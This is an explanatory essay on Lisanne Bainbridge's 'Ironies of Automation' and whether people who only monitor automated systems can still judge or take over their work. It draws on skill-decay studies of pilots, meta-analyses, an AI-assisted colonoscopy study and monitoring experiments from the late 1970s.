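# Ironies of automation: can people who only monitor a machine still judge its work?

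## What did Bainbridge argue in 1983?

Automation seldom moves a whole task from people to machines. An airliner on autopilot or a power station under computer control still has people who check that the machinery works properly and step in when it does not. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement undermines itself. She said that people who no longer do the task lose the practice they need to check the machine or take over from it, and that they need this practice most when the machine fails.

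Bainbridge argued that automation may enlarge the problems with the human operator that it was expected to remove. She called this an "irony", meaning an outcome directly opposite to the expected one. Her paper ran to five pages, including references, and appeared as a "Brief Paper" in *Automatica*, a journal of control engineering. Bainbridge, then at University College London, had presented an earlier version at a conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982. In a 2017 tribute that reuses her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works citing the paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for a 1980 paper by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry that had raised several of the same worries about cockpits. Strauch connects the timing of Bainbridge's paper with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, after which managers, designers and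 regulators called for removing operators from such systems to eliminate operator error.

### Running a plant by hand

Most of Bainbridge's examples come from process plants, such as steelworks, paper mills, chemical works and power stations. Material or energy moves through a long series of stages, and someone has to keep the temperatures, flows or power levels where they should be. Operators do this from a control room, often without seeing the process they control. Under manual control, the operators themselves read the instruments, decide whether a value is drifting, and change the settings to correct it.

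The work is slow and mostly mental. In a paper mill that her colleague John Beishon studied, a change to the first stage of paper-making showed up in the finished product four minutes later and fifty yards further on. Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, described another such job, in which an operator shared out a steelworks' electricity among five furnaces. The electricity board allowed the steelworks a fixed amount each half-hour, with severe penalties for going over. Each furnace had a cycle of about five hours, with some stages drawing a great deal of power and others little or none. Cutting the supply during certain stages harmed the steel. Operators made only nine or ten control actions an hour and thought ahead in between. If a furnace was about to finish a stage that used a lot of power, it was best to do nothing, because the coming drop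 in use would cancel out the present overshoot.

Bainbridge had experienced operators and university students run a computer simulation of this job while thinking aloud. Beginners reacted to each error in power use as it appeared. Experienced operators predicted the next change and often had their response ready before it came. This difference showed in what people said, but the two groups scored nearly alike on measures of control behaviour. An operator's results on an ordinary day may therefore be a poor guide to their understanding.

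Automatic controllers took over the corrections. A controller compares the measured value with a target and adjusts the setting, and a computer can do this for many variables at once. Many complex plants already ran this way by the time of the furnace study, and Bainbridge noted that they might still keep their operators to watch how well the control system performed and to handle situations that nobody had programmed. The operator had become a monitor, someone who watches an automated system and decides whether it is working correctly. The operator's other task is the take-over, the switch from watching the system to doing its work by hand.

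### The argument in six premises

Bainbridge did not set her argument out as a proof, but it comes apart into six premises and a conclusion.

1. Leftover tasks: automation leaves people to monitor and to take over.
2. Disuse: skill and process knowledge form and last only through use with feedback. (Process knowledge is an understanding of how the plant behaves, from which a person can work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation.)
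3. Current state: a person who is not in control lacks the running picture, the up-to-date grasp of the plant's present state that people build while controlling it.
4. Dependence: judging the machine takes knowledge that people gain by doing the task.
5. Attention: people cannot watch for rare faults for long.
6. Outmatched judge: a person cannot check decisions that a machine makes faster or better.

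Conclusion: the monitor can neither judge the machine nor take over from it reliably.

Bainbridge's premises support different halves of her conclusion. Operators cannot take over well because their skills fade with disuse and they lack a running picture of the plant. They cannot judge the machine's work well because their attention wanders and the machine outperforms them. The two halves are linked by the premise that judging the work depends on knowing how to do it. Without that premise, an operator could forget how to run the plant and still tell whether the computer was running it properly. One part of the argument can also fail without the rest failing. For example, a plant with excellent alarms might escape the attention problem and still have operators who cannot take over.

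In Bainbridge's account, a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate him. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little thought given to them. This does not eliminate human error, because designers also make mistakes. Bainbridge called these mistakes a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that the people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. The operator's remaining job is both boring and very responsible. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

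### Why the take-over goes wrong

Bainbridge argued that manual skills deteriorate without practice, especially the ability to judge how far to move a control (which engineers call gain) and when to move it. When experienced operators make a step change, which means moving the output of the process from one level to another, they use as few actions as possible, and the output moves smoothly and quickly to the new level. With a novice, the output swings back and forth around the target. Someone who was once an expert but has spent years monitoring may therefore take over as a novice. They have to wait for the effect of each action before choosing the next, and if the reading looks wrong, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last action. Something has probably already failed when they take over, so the plant needs unusual actions from an operator who is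 more skilled and less busy than average.

Disuse also affects process knowledge. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge's example was any school subject her readers had passed an exam in and not thought about since. She also argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. People who learn theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it, because they have no framework that gives it meaning, and will not remember much of it either.

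Bainbridge cited several studies to support the contrast between experts and novices, but none to support her claim that an expert who stops practising slides back towards novice level. That claim rests on common knowledge about rusty skills. Comparing experts with novices cannot show how fast one person declines, or which abilities are lost.

Bainbridge had her own evidence for the running picture, which she called "working storage". In the furnace study, operators used quiet periods to review what stage each furnace had reached and what would come next. Later they often relied on that memory instead of reading the panel again. They mostly remembered conclusions, such as which furnace would change next and what to do when it did. Strauch thinks the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen was probably the strongest influence on the 1983 paper. Bainbridge has rejected that view, and at least the running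 picture came directly from her furnace work.

Operators need time to build a mental picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for it. A monitor who has to act at once doesn't have that time and must decide on minimum information. Recent practice doesn't solve this, because an operator who ran the plant by hand yesterday still has the skill but doesn't know the plant's state today. Even when operators are in control, they can fail to keep their picture up to date, which is why some experienced operators in the furnace study performed poorly.

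### Why the judging goes wrong

Bainbridge's first objection to having the monitor only notice faults and call the supervisor was that the supervisor has the same problem, since he or she has not been practising either.

Bainbridge also cited experiments on watchkeeping, which had found that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm system has stopped working, and operators will not closely watch a system that has run acceptably for a long time. The classic way to force operators to pay attention was to make them keep a log of the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

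Even an attentive operator may see no sign of a developing fault, because automatic control corrects for it as it would for any other disturbance. If a pipe slowly blocks, for example, the controller opens the valve a little further each hour, which keeps the flow on target until the valve is fully open. By the time a trend appears on the display, the fault may be beyond control.

The last obstacle is the quality of the machine's decisions. Bainbridge gave two reasons why the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". First, if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The monitor can only judge at some higher level whether the results look "acceptable". Second, if the plant uses a computer because human judgement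 is not good enough for these decisions, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the computer and the monitor disagree. If the monitor's decision stands, there was little reason to install the computer, but if the computer's does, there is little reason to have a monitor.

The speed argument is weaker when the monitor has time, because a person can slowly recheck what a machine worked out quickly. Extra time does not weaken the authority argument, but that argument depends on the monitor's judgement being worse than the machine's in every case. A person who makes worse decisions than the computer on average might still recognise particular cases in which the computer has gone badly wrong. Bainbridge did not discuss that possibility.

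### How much does a monitor need to know?

Parts of Bainbridge's paper support the idea that monitoring a process depends on being able to run it, and other parts count against it. Bainbridge asked whether an unskilled operator could do the monitoring, and answered that in complex operations the monitor needs to know what the correct behaviour of the process would be. In a batch process, for example, the variables have to follow a particular path over time, so a temperature that is right in the second hour can be wrong in the third. Such knowledge, she wrote, requires "either special training or special displays". The monitor does not have to be able to run the batch by hand, let alone do so regularly, to meet this requirement. Someone who has learned the right curve, or can see it on the screen next to the actual one, could meet it.

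A few paragraphs later she summed up the problem as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone actively controlling the process as it runs. Taken literally, this rules out the trained monitor with a good display, whom she had just allowed for.

One can partly reconcile the passages. The paradox covers monitoring and take-over together, and the strong claim is plausible for take-over, since only a person in control has a running picture of the process. She also introduced the paradox with "one might state", which suggests she did not mean every word literally. When she returned to displays that show target values, she doubted that they would solve the problem because operators will not watch a display when failure is very unlikely, a computer able to generate the right values should do the comparing itself,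 and the operator then has no way to check the computer. These objections concern attention and trust in the source of the display, not whether a person who has never run the process can understand what the display shows.

Later readers have often kept only the stronger claim. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, the safety scholars Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) report her as saying that monitors cannot really be unskilled, because they would not know what they were looking at or for. She had raised this as a question and answered it with two options. Their version is a flat denial, although it leaves open how a monitor might acquire the skill. Uwe Friedrichsen goes further in *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay that applies her paper to AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own). He takes the paradox as the core of the paper and concludes that people can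 monitor an AI system properly only if they do its exact work all day. He discusses her monitoring passage at length but omits the sentence about special training and special displays.

If the strong version is right, only people who practise a task can judge a machine that does it, and their judgement should decay once they stop practising. If the weak version is right, a person with suitable instruction or tools can judge work they could not produce. Bainbridge's text supports both versions and reports no experiment that could decide between them.

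### Skills left over from manual work

Bainbridge argued that the automated plants of 1983 were not obviously failing because the people monitoring them had once operated them manually. These monitors had spent years learning how the plant behaved by controlling it themselves, which she thought was the only way to learn it. There was some concern, she wrote, that the automated systems of the day were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Automation relied on those skills but gave new operators no way to develop them.

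If she was right, a good safety record in the early years of automation is little evidence that the arrangement can last. The problem also changes as the workforce does. Former operators can suffer skill fade, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, whereas their successors never acquired the skill. A refresher course may help the former operators, but their successors would need to learn from the beginning, in a plant that no longer offers the work from which people used to learn. The remark is also hard to test, because the generation whose performance matters most enters the control room only after the system has had years to establish its reputation.

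The same reasoning led Bainbridge to suggest that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, which she called "perhaps the final irony". Operators whose system often raises alarms get plenty of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it as part of their normal work, but they get none if the system almost never needs them. The need for more training is a problem for a company that bought the system to save on operators. Bainbridge made the point tentatively and gave no figures. Baxter and colleagues reviewed published cases in *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?* (2012) and came to much the same view, that the further we push technology, the more we need highly skilled and well-practised people as a last line of defence. They acknowledged that relying on reported cases made it hard to say how widespread the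 problems were.

### The limit she set herself

Bainbridge ended with a qualification that most summaries leave out. People working without time pressure, she wrote, "can be impressive problem solvers", but they are less effective under pressure. Her evidence, offered a little tongue-in-cheek, was the set of ingenious suggestions she had just reviewed for helping operators, so the problem solvers she meant were the engineers and psychologists who had thought them up at their desks.

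The qualification still matters, because much of the argument depends on how much time the operator has. With enough time, a person can work out the current state of the process from scratch, recheck a decision they could not follow in real time, and look things up. They also don't need an expert's fine timing to make a step change. Bainbridge distinguished processes by how much time they allow for a response. She thought that only an automatic response would do where a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, whereas an operator can handle a shut-down by hand if the process allows several minutes to work out what is happening.

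More time does not solve every problem. A person who has never understood the process may study its readings for a week and learn nothing from them, and the authority argument holds however much time the person has. People can also be under pressure when there is no emergency. Friedrichsen concedes in the second part of his essay that office work rarely demands action within seconds, but points out that employers who buy AI for superhuman output will want the person checking it to keep up.

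### Three ways for a check to fail

"The monitor missed it" can describe three different events, and Bainbridge's paper contains the ideas behind all three but does not distinguish them. For example, the computer running a batch process might start heating the vessel ten minutes too early while one operator is on watch.

The attention premise is based on the operator's failure to notice a problem. The operator may be looking elsewhere, or may copy the temperature into the log without taking it in. They know that the heating should start later and would have objected if they had noticed.

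The operator may also notice that the heating has started early but defer to the computer, assuming there is a good reason for it. This is easy to understand given the premise that the computer outmatches the person judging it, and it can be reasonable. If the computer has been right in nearly every past disagreement, deferring is the better bet each time, even though the computer is wrong this time.

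An operator may also look carefully, be willing to overrule the computer, and still see nothing wrong, because they no longer know when the heating should start. This failure requires both disuse and dependence. An operator of a later generation may never have known when the heating should start.

In each case the batch is ruined and the record shows a fault that the operator missed, so we cannot work out from a count of missed faults which of the three happened. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. An alarm may alert an operator who was not looking, but it does little for one who cannot tell whether the alarm is false. Telling people to trust the computer less might help those who defer to it, but it would make those who do not know more suspicious without making them better able to act on their suspicion. To separate the three, an investigator has to find out where the operator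 was looking, and then how the same operator judges the same case without seeing the computer's answer.

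## Which skills fade when a machine does the work?

Bainbridge's disuse premise is that people keep their skills and their knowledge of a process only by using them and getting feedback. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied what happens to unused skills and knowledge, usually by training people, leaving them without practice for a while, and then testing them again.

Studies of complete disuse probably overstate how much skill people lose when they monitor a machine, because monitors still do some of the work. An airline pilot whose autopilot flies most of the route still watches the instruments and sometimes flies by hand. But these studies do indicate which kinds of skill are easily lost.

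### What people lose when they stop altogether

In an experiment published in 1971 and often cited in later work on pilots, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups to fly by instruments in a simulator, giving one group twice as much training as the other. They retested both groups after four months without flying. Both groups could still control the aircraft. Some of their losses in control were statistically reliable, but none was large enough to matter in operation. They had forgotten much more of the set procedures, which require a pilot to carry out separate steps in the right order, and those losses did matter in practice.

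In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) started from this result. They distinguish "hand-eye" skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) from cognitive skills, such as remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remain, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is abnormal. They interpret the 1971 results to mean that hand-eye skills last if people learn them well and practise occasionally, whereas cognitive skills need frequent practice however well people learned them.

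Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) found much more evidence that points the same way. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, they pooled 178 results from about fifty articles on people who had learned a task and then not used it. They measured loss as the fall in the average score between the end of training and the retest, in standard deviations. A loss of 1.0 means the new average is a score that about five in six of the group had beaten at the end of training. Losses were close to zero within a day and above 1.0 after more than a year. Across all intervals, people lost 0.75 on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones. The gap between speed (0.32) and accuracy (1.00) was wider. If the same pattern holds within one person, someone returning to a task may work at nearly the old pace but make more mistakes.

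These averages are too rough to give a forgetting curve. About half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. The losses also did not rise steadily with time. People tested after one to three months had lost less, on average, than people tested within the first week, presumably because the studies used different tasks. Laboratory studies produced 88% of the results.

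Arthur and colleagues expected skill at continuous tasks, such as steering, to last better than skill at tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. They found the reverse, which seems to contradict the 1971 experiment. They suspected that the mix of studies explained the result. Their "continuous" category included problem solving and contained 85 of the 109 results on cognitive tasks, which would have lowered its average. The difference between physical and cognitive tasks is therefore better supported than the difference between continuous and step-by-step ones.

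### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues asked whether the same split appears in people who kept working while machines did much of the work. They recruited 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. They had spent 73% of their career hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each new waypoint.

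The pilots flew a full simulator at a NASA research centre in California. To test hand-eye skills, the researchers varied how much help the pilots had while following a programmed route:

- **Full automation:** the autopilot moved the controls and the autothrottle set the engine power.
- **Manual control:** pilots moved the controls themselves, following a flight director, a display that works out which control movements to make. The autothrottle stayed on.
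- **Raw data:** pilots had neither autopilot nor flight director, and controlled the aircraft and its engines by reading the basic instruments.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. During the arrival, each pilot had to hold three courses, three altitudes and three speeds, or 48 of each across the group. On raw data, they strayed off course once, missed five altitudes by more than 300 feet and missed seven speeds by more than 10 knots. With full automation, they missed one altitude and four speeds. On the final approach, a few pilots drifted off the landing path, but they noticed quickly and broke off to try again.

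The pilots' hand flying was weakest during the missed approach, the climb away from an abandoned landing. They had little time, and by the paper's counts they missed 12 of 32 speeds on raw data and 2 of 32 with the flight director, although one sentence in the text reverses this comparison. Casner and colleagues described the hand-eye skills as "mostly intact", which seems fair for routine flying but generous for the busiest few minutes. They found no significant difference between conditions on the arrival, but a test on 16 people can easily miss a real difference.

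Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots find their way with VORs, radio beacons on the ground that pilots used before the computer took over. All but one pilot could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. Most of them had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next:

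- Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude that they had just read off the chart and spoken aloud.
- Four failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart.
- Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Seven misjudged the missed approach point, the place where a pilot who cannot land must start to climb away.
- Six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

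Only one of the 16 completed the whole exercise without any of the listed errors.

Casner and colleagues attribute the contrast largely to the type of skill, but hand-flying may have survived partly because some pilots still practised it. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp, though only two switched off the flight director as well. None ever practised navigating by beacons alone.

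### Noticing a fault and dealing with it

The researchers then tested the same pilots with three instrument failures. They had secretly disabled the system that normally detects such faults, alerts the crew and recommends a response. In two cases, a lagging altimeter and a skewed heading indicator, other instruments still showed the correct value. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
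|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeeds wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but this did not keep them out of trouble. The five who did not look at another altimeter all strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the eleven who did look. At least nine of the 16 must have both diagnosed the altimeter fault and strayed, so for many of them the diagnosis did not help in time. The airspeed fault was the most dangerous. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, as they should, but only five added power. Half of the pilots had the problem under control after one or two warnings, while the other half had between four and thirteen warnings.

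Noticing probably held up better because it demands less of the pilot. A pilot who scans the instruments in a practiced pattern can see on the panel that one reading does not fit the rest. To diagnose the fault, they must recall which sensors feed which instruments, think of a test and decide which reading to believe, all while flying the aircraft. The warning system normally does this diagnosis for them. The pilots may also have noticed more in the simulator than they would on an ordinary flight, since pilots who know that researchers are testing them expect something to go wrong.

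In the altimeter case, three-quarters of the pilots disregarded good guidance from the flight director and followed the broken instrument, so these failures do not look like too much trust in automation. Of the three ways a check can fail (not looking, deferring to the machine, and not knowing), this is closest to not knowing, or at least not working out what was wrong soon enough.

Seven pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may drill pilots in a few familiar failures and leave them unprepared for others. The comparison is weak, though, because it included only 16 pilots and relied on what they remembered of their training.

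### Does following along keep a skill alive?

Pilots are supposed to check the computer's work as it goes, for example by making a rough calculation of their own when it picks a point to begin the descent. If they do, monitoring is itself a kind of practice. Arthur and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that gives this idea some independent support. It found that mental practice, running through a task in one's head, helps people retain skills, and helps more with cognitive tasks than with physical ones. Arthur and colleagues left studies with mental rehearsal out of their own figures because they counted mental rehearsal as using the skill. People who think along with the machine they monitor might therefore keep the cognitive skills that otherwise fade fastest.

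Casner and colleagues tested this indirectly by asking the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. During the hand-flying tests, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with full automation, about 12% with manual control and 7% on raw data. Navigating without the computer cut the figure from 20% to 5%. So automation freed up attention, and pilots used a fair amount of it for unrelated thoughts.

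The pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was .56, so mind-wandering statistically accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. For the airspeed fault, the correlation between mind-wandering over the whole session and the number of stall warnings was .76. The researchers see this as support for the view that pilots whose minds habitually wander while the computer flies lose their skills through disuse.

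That could be right, but the data fit other explanations about equally well. A pilot whose mind wanders during the test may make errors because of it, even if their skills have not declined. Tiredness or lack of interest on the day could cause both the wandering and the errors. The researchers' explanation depends on a habit that extends over years, but they measured a single session of about five hours. The size of the link is also very uncertain, because with 16 pilots a correlation of .56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .1 to about .8. To settle the matter, someone would have to encourage one group of pilots to follow the computer closely, leave another group alone, and test both again months or years later.

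The lack of a comparison group is a bigger gap. Casner and colleagues did not test pilots who had always flown without automation, or the same pilots earlier in their careers. All 16 said they had received considerable training with beacons, so most of them were probably once better at using them. But nobody knows how many errors a 1970s pilot would have made in the same exercise, which used an airport most of these pilots had never flown to and a copilot told not to volunteer advice. It is also unclear how well the volunteers represent other pilots, because people who doubt their hand-flying may not come forward. My best guess is that the pattern across skills is real but the size of the decline is unknown.

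### Do long careers protect manual skill?

Larger studies suggest that hand-flying suffers more than the 747 results imply. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand from raw data. Gan and Gan (2026), who review the evidence on skill loss in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report that recent flying practice predicted these pilots' performance more strongly than total flying experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues had found in 2010 that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. Long experience seems to do little to protect these skills when a pilot has flown little in the past year.

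This conflicts less with the 747 study than it may seem, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, and a pilot's flying can become rougher without deviating that far. A sample of 126 also makes a modest effect easier to detect. Together, the three studies suggest that hand-flying becomes rougher before it becomes unsafe, which is close to what Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer saw after four months.

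Correlations between skill and recent practice don't prove that practice maintains skill, because nobody assigned the practice at random. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, may also differ from short-haul pilots in age, aircraft and working hours. Still, a direct effect of practice is the simplest explanation, and regulators have found it plausible enough to require airline pilots to have made recent take-offs and landings.

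Pilots may not notice their own decline, and those who overrate their skill have little reason to ask for practice. The Flight Safety Foundation concluded that a group of tested airline pilots, and their airlines, had "failed to maintain their perceived level of manual flight skills".

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The examples so far concern people operating equipment, but medicine offers a case closer to pure judgement. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the lining of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can now flag suspicious spots in the same video.

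Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after several medical centres introduced such a system. The share of examinations that detected an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

A strength of this comparison is that the researchers looked at what doctors found in actual patients when they worked without the aid, whereas many studies of AI assistance measure only how people do with it. But the study was observational, and Gan and Gan point out that it cannot separate a loss of skill from changes in effort, in the mix of patients or in other conditions.

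If clinics tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, doctors would find fewer in the remaining examinations even if they searched as well as ever. Workload or staffing may also have changed over the same period, and ruling that out would require a comparison with centres that never adopted AI. Reduced effort is harder to distinguish from lost skill. A doctor used to having suspicious spots flagged may look less actively without the flags. This harms patients just as much, but the doctor still has the ability. A reminder to search carefully might quickly restore the doctor's performance, whereas a lost ability would need retraining.

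Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing the same doctors a fixed set of recorded examinations before and after AI arrives, and comparing them with colleagues who never work with it. Using the same recordings would remove differences between patients, and asking doctors to search some recordings as hard as they can would help separate effort from ability. In September 2026, Gan and Gan still called for a study that follows people's practice over time and repeatedly tests their unaided performance. They regard the colonoscopy result as the closest evidence on whether people can still check after working with an automated checker, but not as proof of why detection fell.

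If the drop does reflect lost skill, it would suggest that perceptual skills fade too, since finding an adenoma depends on telling one pattern from another at a glance. Arthur and colleagues did not set out to study perceptual skills and named them as a subject for future work, so their figures offer little guide to how quickly these skills decline. The doctors would also have lost part of their ability to judge, whereas most of the pilots' errors were in doing the task.

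### How quickly does it happen?

The most extensive estimates of how fast skills fade come from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers only skills that involve movement, from typing to surgery. Without practice, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about thirteen months. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation based on nearly the same set of results, estimates that someone whose accuracy was in the middle of the group at the end of training would perform like someone at the 16th percentile after nine to twelve months without practice.

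These figures may not apply directly to people who monitor machines. Nearly half of the gaps that Tatel analysed lasted a week or less, so the estimates for a year are based on relatively few studies. Many experiments on skill loss also stop training at the first error-free attempt, whereas someone who ran a plant by hand for twenty years has practised far beyond that point, which generally slows the loss. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from job-related training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relation between the size of the loss and the length of the gap.

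Even a little use seems to help preserve a skill. Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the task, or took an earlier retest, during the gap. That fits the contrast between the pilots' hand-flying, which most practised now and then, and their beacon navigation, which none practised.

People also relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. In a 1906 study that Tatel describes, a psychologist named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. He and other early experimenters did clearly worse on their first attempts after a break, but they relearned in less time than they had first taken. Tatel warns that many later studies average several attempts at the retest, which includes relearning in the score and makes the loss look smaller than it was. The first attempt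 is the one that matters for take-over, because an operator facing a failing plant cannot practice first.

The evidence is less clear on which skills fade fastest. Tatel sorted tasks by occupation and by the physical abilities they require, but learned little from this. Skill at simple tasks and artificial laboratory tasks faded faster than skill at complex, real-world ones, which is mildly reassuring for skilled trades, but he regards the question as mostly unresolved beyond that. Because he left out purely mental tasks, his results can't confirm that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. The evidence for that comes mainly from Arthur and colleagues and from the studies of pilots.

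If Casner and colleagues are right, Bainbridge's premise holds but her emphasis on manual control needs adjusting. Pilots retain manual control better than their other skills, and an experienced pilot who has grown rusty is still far more capable than the novice she warned of. Her plant operators may be worse off than pilots. Controlling a furnace or a paper mill by hand took little hand-eye skill and a lot of prediction, so it depended mostly on the kind of thinking that pilots lost. Casner and colleagues caution that their results depend on pilots having mastered hand-flying in the first place, and may not hold for a generation that trains with less of it.

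## Must a monitor be able to do the job?

A pilot who has grown rusty at navigating by radio beacon may still be able to tell whether the computer is navigating correctly. Whether the rust matters depends on Bainbridge's dependence premise, that judging a machine takes knowledge people gain by doing its task. People use this premise to make at least three different claims:

- Doing a task helps a person judge how well a machine does it.
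- Having done the task at some point in the past is enough.
- Being able to do the task now is necessary.

Suppose a plant has three candidates to watch the computer that runs its batch process. Ann ran batches by hand until last week. Bill ran them for years but stopped a decade ago. Carol has never run one, but she has studied the temperature curves. If experience running batches helps but isn't necessary, Ann and Bill should tend to judge the computer's work better than Carol, who may still be good enough. If past experience is enough, Bill should judge as well as Ann. If current ability is necessary, only Ann qualifies, and she will stop qualifying once she has lost the skill through years of only watching.

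The claims also have different consequences for the plant. If past experience is enough, one apprenticeship is sufficient for a whole career, but if current ability is necessary, the plant has to keep every monitor in practice for as long as they work there. Saying that people who have stopped doing a task "can no longer judge" it requires the claim about current ability, or something close to it.

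### Steering a cursor, or watching an autopilot steer it

The most direct evidence comes from laboratory experiments at the University of Illinois in the late 1970s. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) tested five students from a basic flight training course. On a small screen, a cursor had to stay on a target that moved along a partly predictable path. The student steered the cursor with a joystick on some trials and watched an autopilot steer it on others. In both cases, random disturbances pushed the cursor, much as gusts push an aircraft. The researchers adjusted the autopilot for each student so that it followed the target about as accurately as the student did.

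Every so often the computer changed how the cursor responded to the stick, without warning. Normally, moving the stick to one side mostly set the cursor's speed. After the change it mostly set the cursor's acceleration, as the weight on acceleration in the control formula jumped from 0.3 to 0.9. The cursor then kept gathering speed for as long as the stick stayed over, so whoever was steering had to start slowing it down well before it reached the target. Students pulled a trigger when they thought the response had changed. If they didn't pull it within six seconds, the response went back to normal and the change counted as missed. The computer made these changes only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise the cursor would have jumped and made the change obvious.

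Either group might have been expected to do better. People who steer can compare the command they have just given with what the cursor does, whereas people who watch see only the result and cannot easily tell the autopilot's corrections from the effects of the gusts. But people who steer well may hide the fault from themselves, because they compensate for the change and the cursor stays near the target. Wickens and Kessel mention an earlier researcher's anecdotes about people who had adapted to such a change without noticing it, and Bainbridge described automatic controllers masking faults in the same way. Watching is also less work, which should leave more attention for spotting the fault.

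All five students responded faster when they steered. With no other task to do, however, all five caught more of the changes when watching, on average about 69% against 48% when steering. Part of the gap arose because they were readier to report a change when watching, since they also gave slightly more false alarms (about 14 per hundred six-second intervals, against 12). Wickens and Kessel called steering "only slightly less accurate" on a measure that allows for false alarms, and judged it better overall because responses were faster.

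Summaries can miss this trade-off. Micalizzi (1981), in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, says the version of the study published in 1979 showed that steering had an advantage in both speed and accuracy, but the 1977 figures do not show an advantage in both. The gain in speed was also small in absolute terms. In trial runs, responses peaked about three seconds after the change and fell to a background level by six seconds. Saving a second could matter a great deal during a landing but hardly at all in a paper mill.

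### Does practice at steering make a better watcher?

The same five students had taken turns steering and watching, so when they watched they could use anything they had learned from steering. To separate the two, Kessel and Wickens divided 18 new students into three groups for their 1978 conference paper, *The Internal Model*, and tested them over two three-day blocks. The first day of each block was for training, when the students practised with both the normal and the changed response and saw examples of the change. On each of the other two days, they did 15 trials, each lasting two and a half minutes and containing about five changes.

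| Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 | What the first three days did for the next three |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | Watched | They watched better than people who were watching for the first time |
| Watched | Steered | They had an early advantage, which was gone by the second test day |
| Watched | Watched | They did not improve |

During the first three days, the students who steered were faster and more accurate than those who watched. On a score combining speed and accuracy, the gap was roughly five times as large as in the earlier experiment.

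The students who steered first and then watched matter most for the dependence premise. Their steering experience made them better at detecting changes while watching. Familiarity with the laboratory probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the students who watched for all six days were just as familiar with it and did not improve. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, also report that monitors with manual experience relied on different perceptual cues from those without it. Steering seems to have taught them what to look for. The article reports that time spent watching did not make students better at detecting changes while steering.

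However, earlier practice at steering did not fully make up for no longer steering. In the second half of the experiment, the students who were now steering still outperformed those who had switched from steering to watching, but by less than before. Both groups had spent three days in the other role, so the remaining gap presumably comes from being in control at the time. That is closer to Bainbridge's premise about the running picture than to her premise about dependence.

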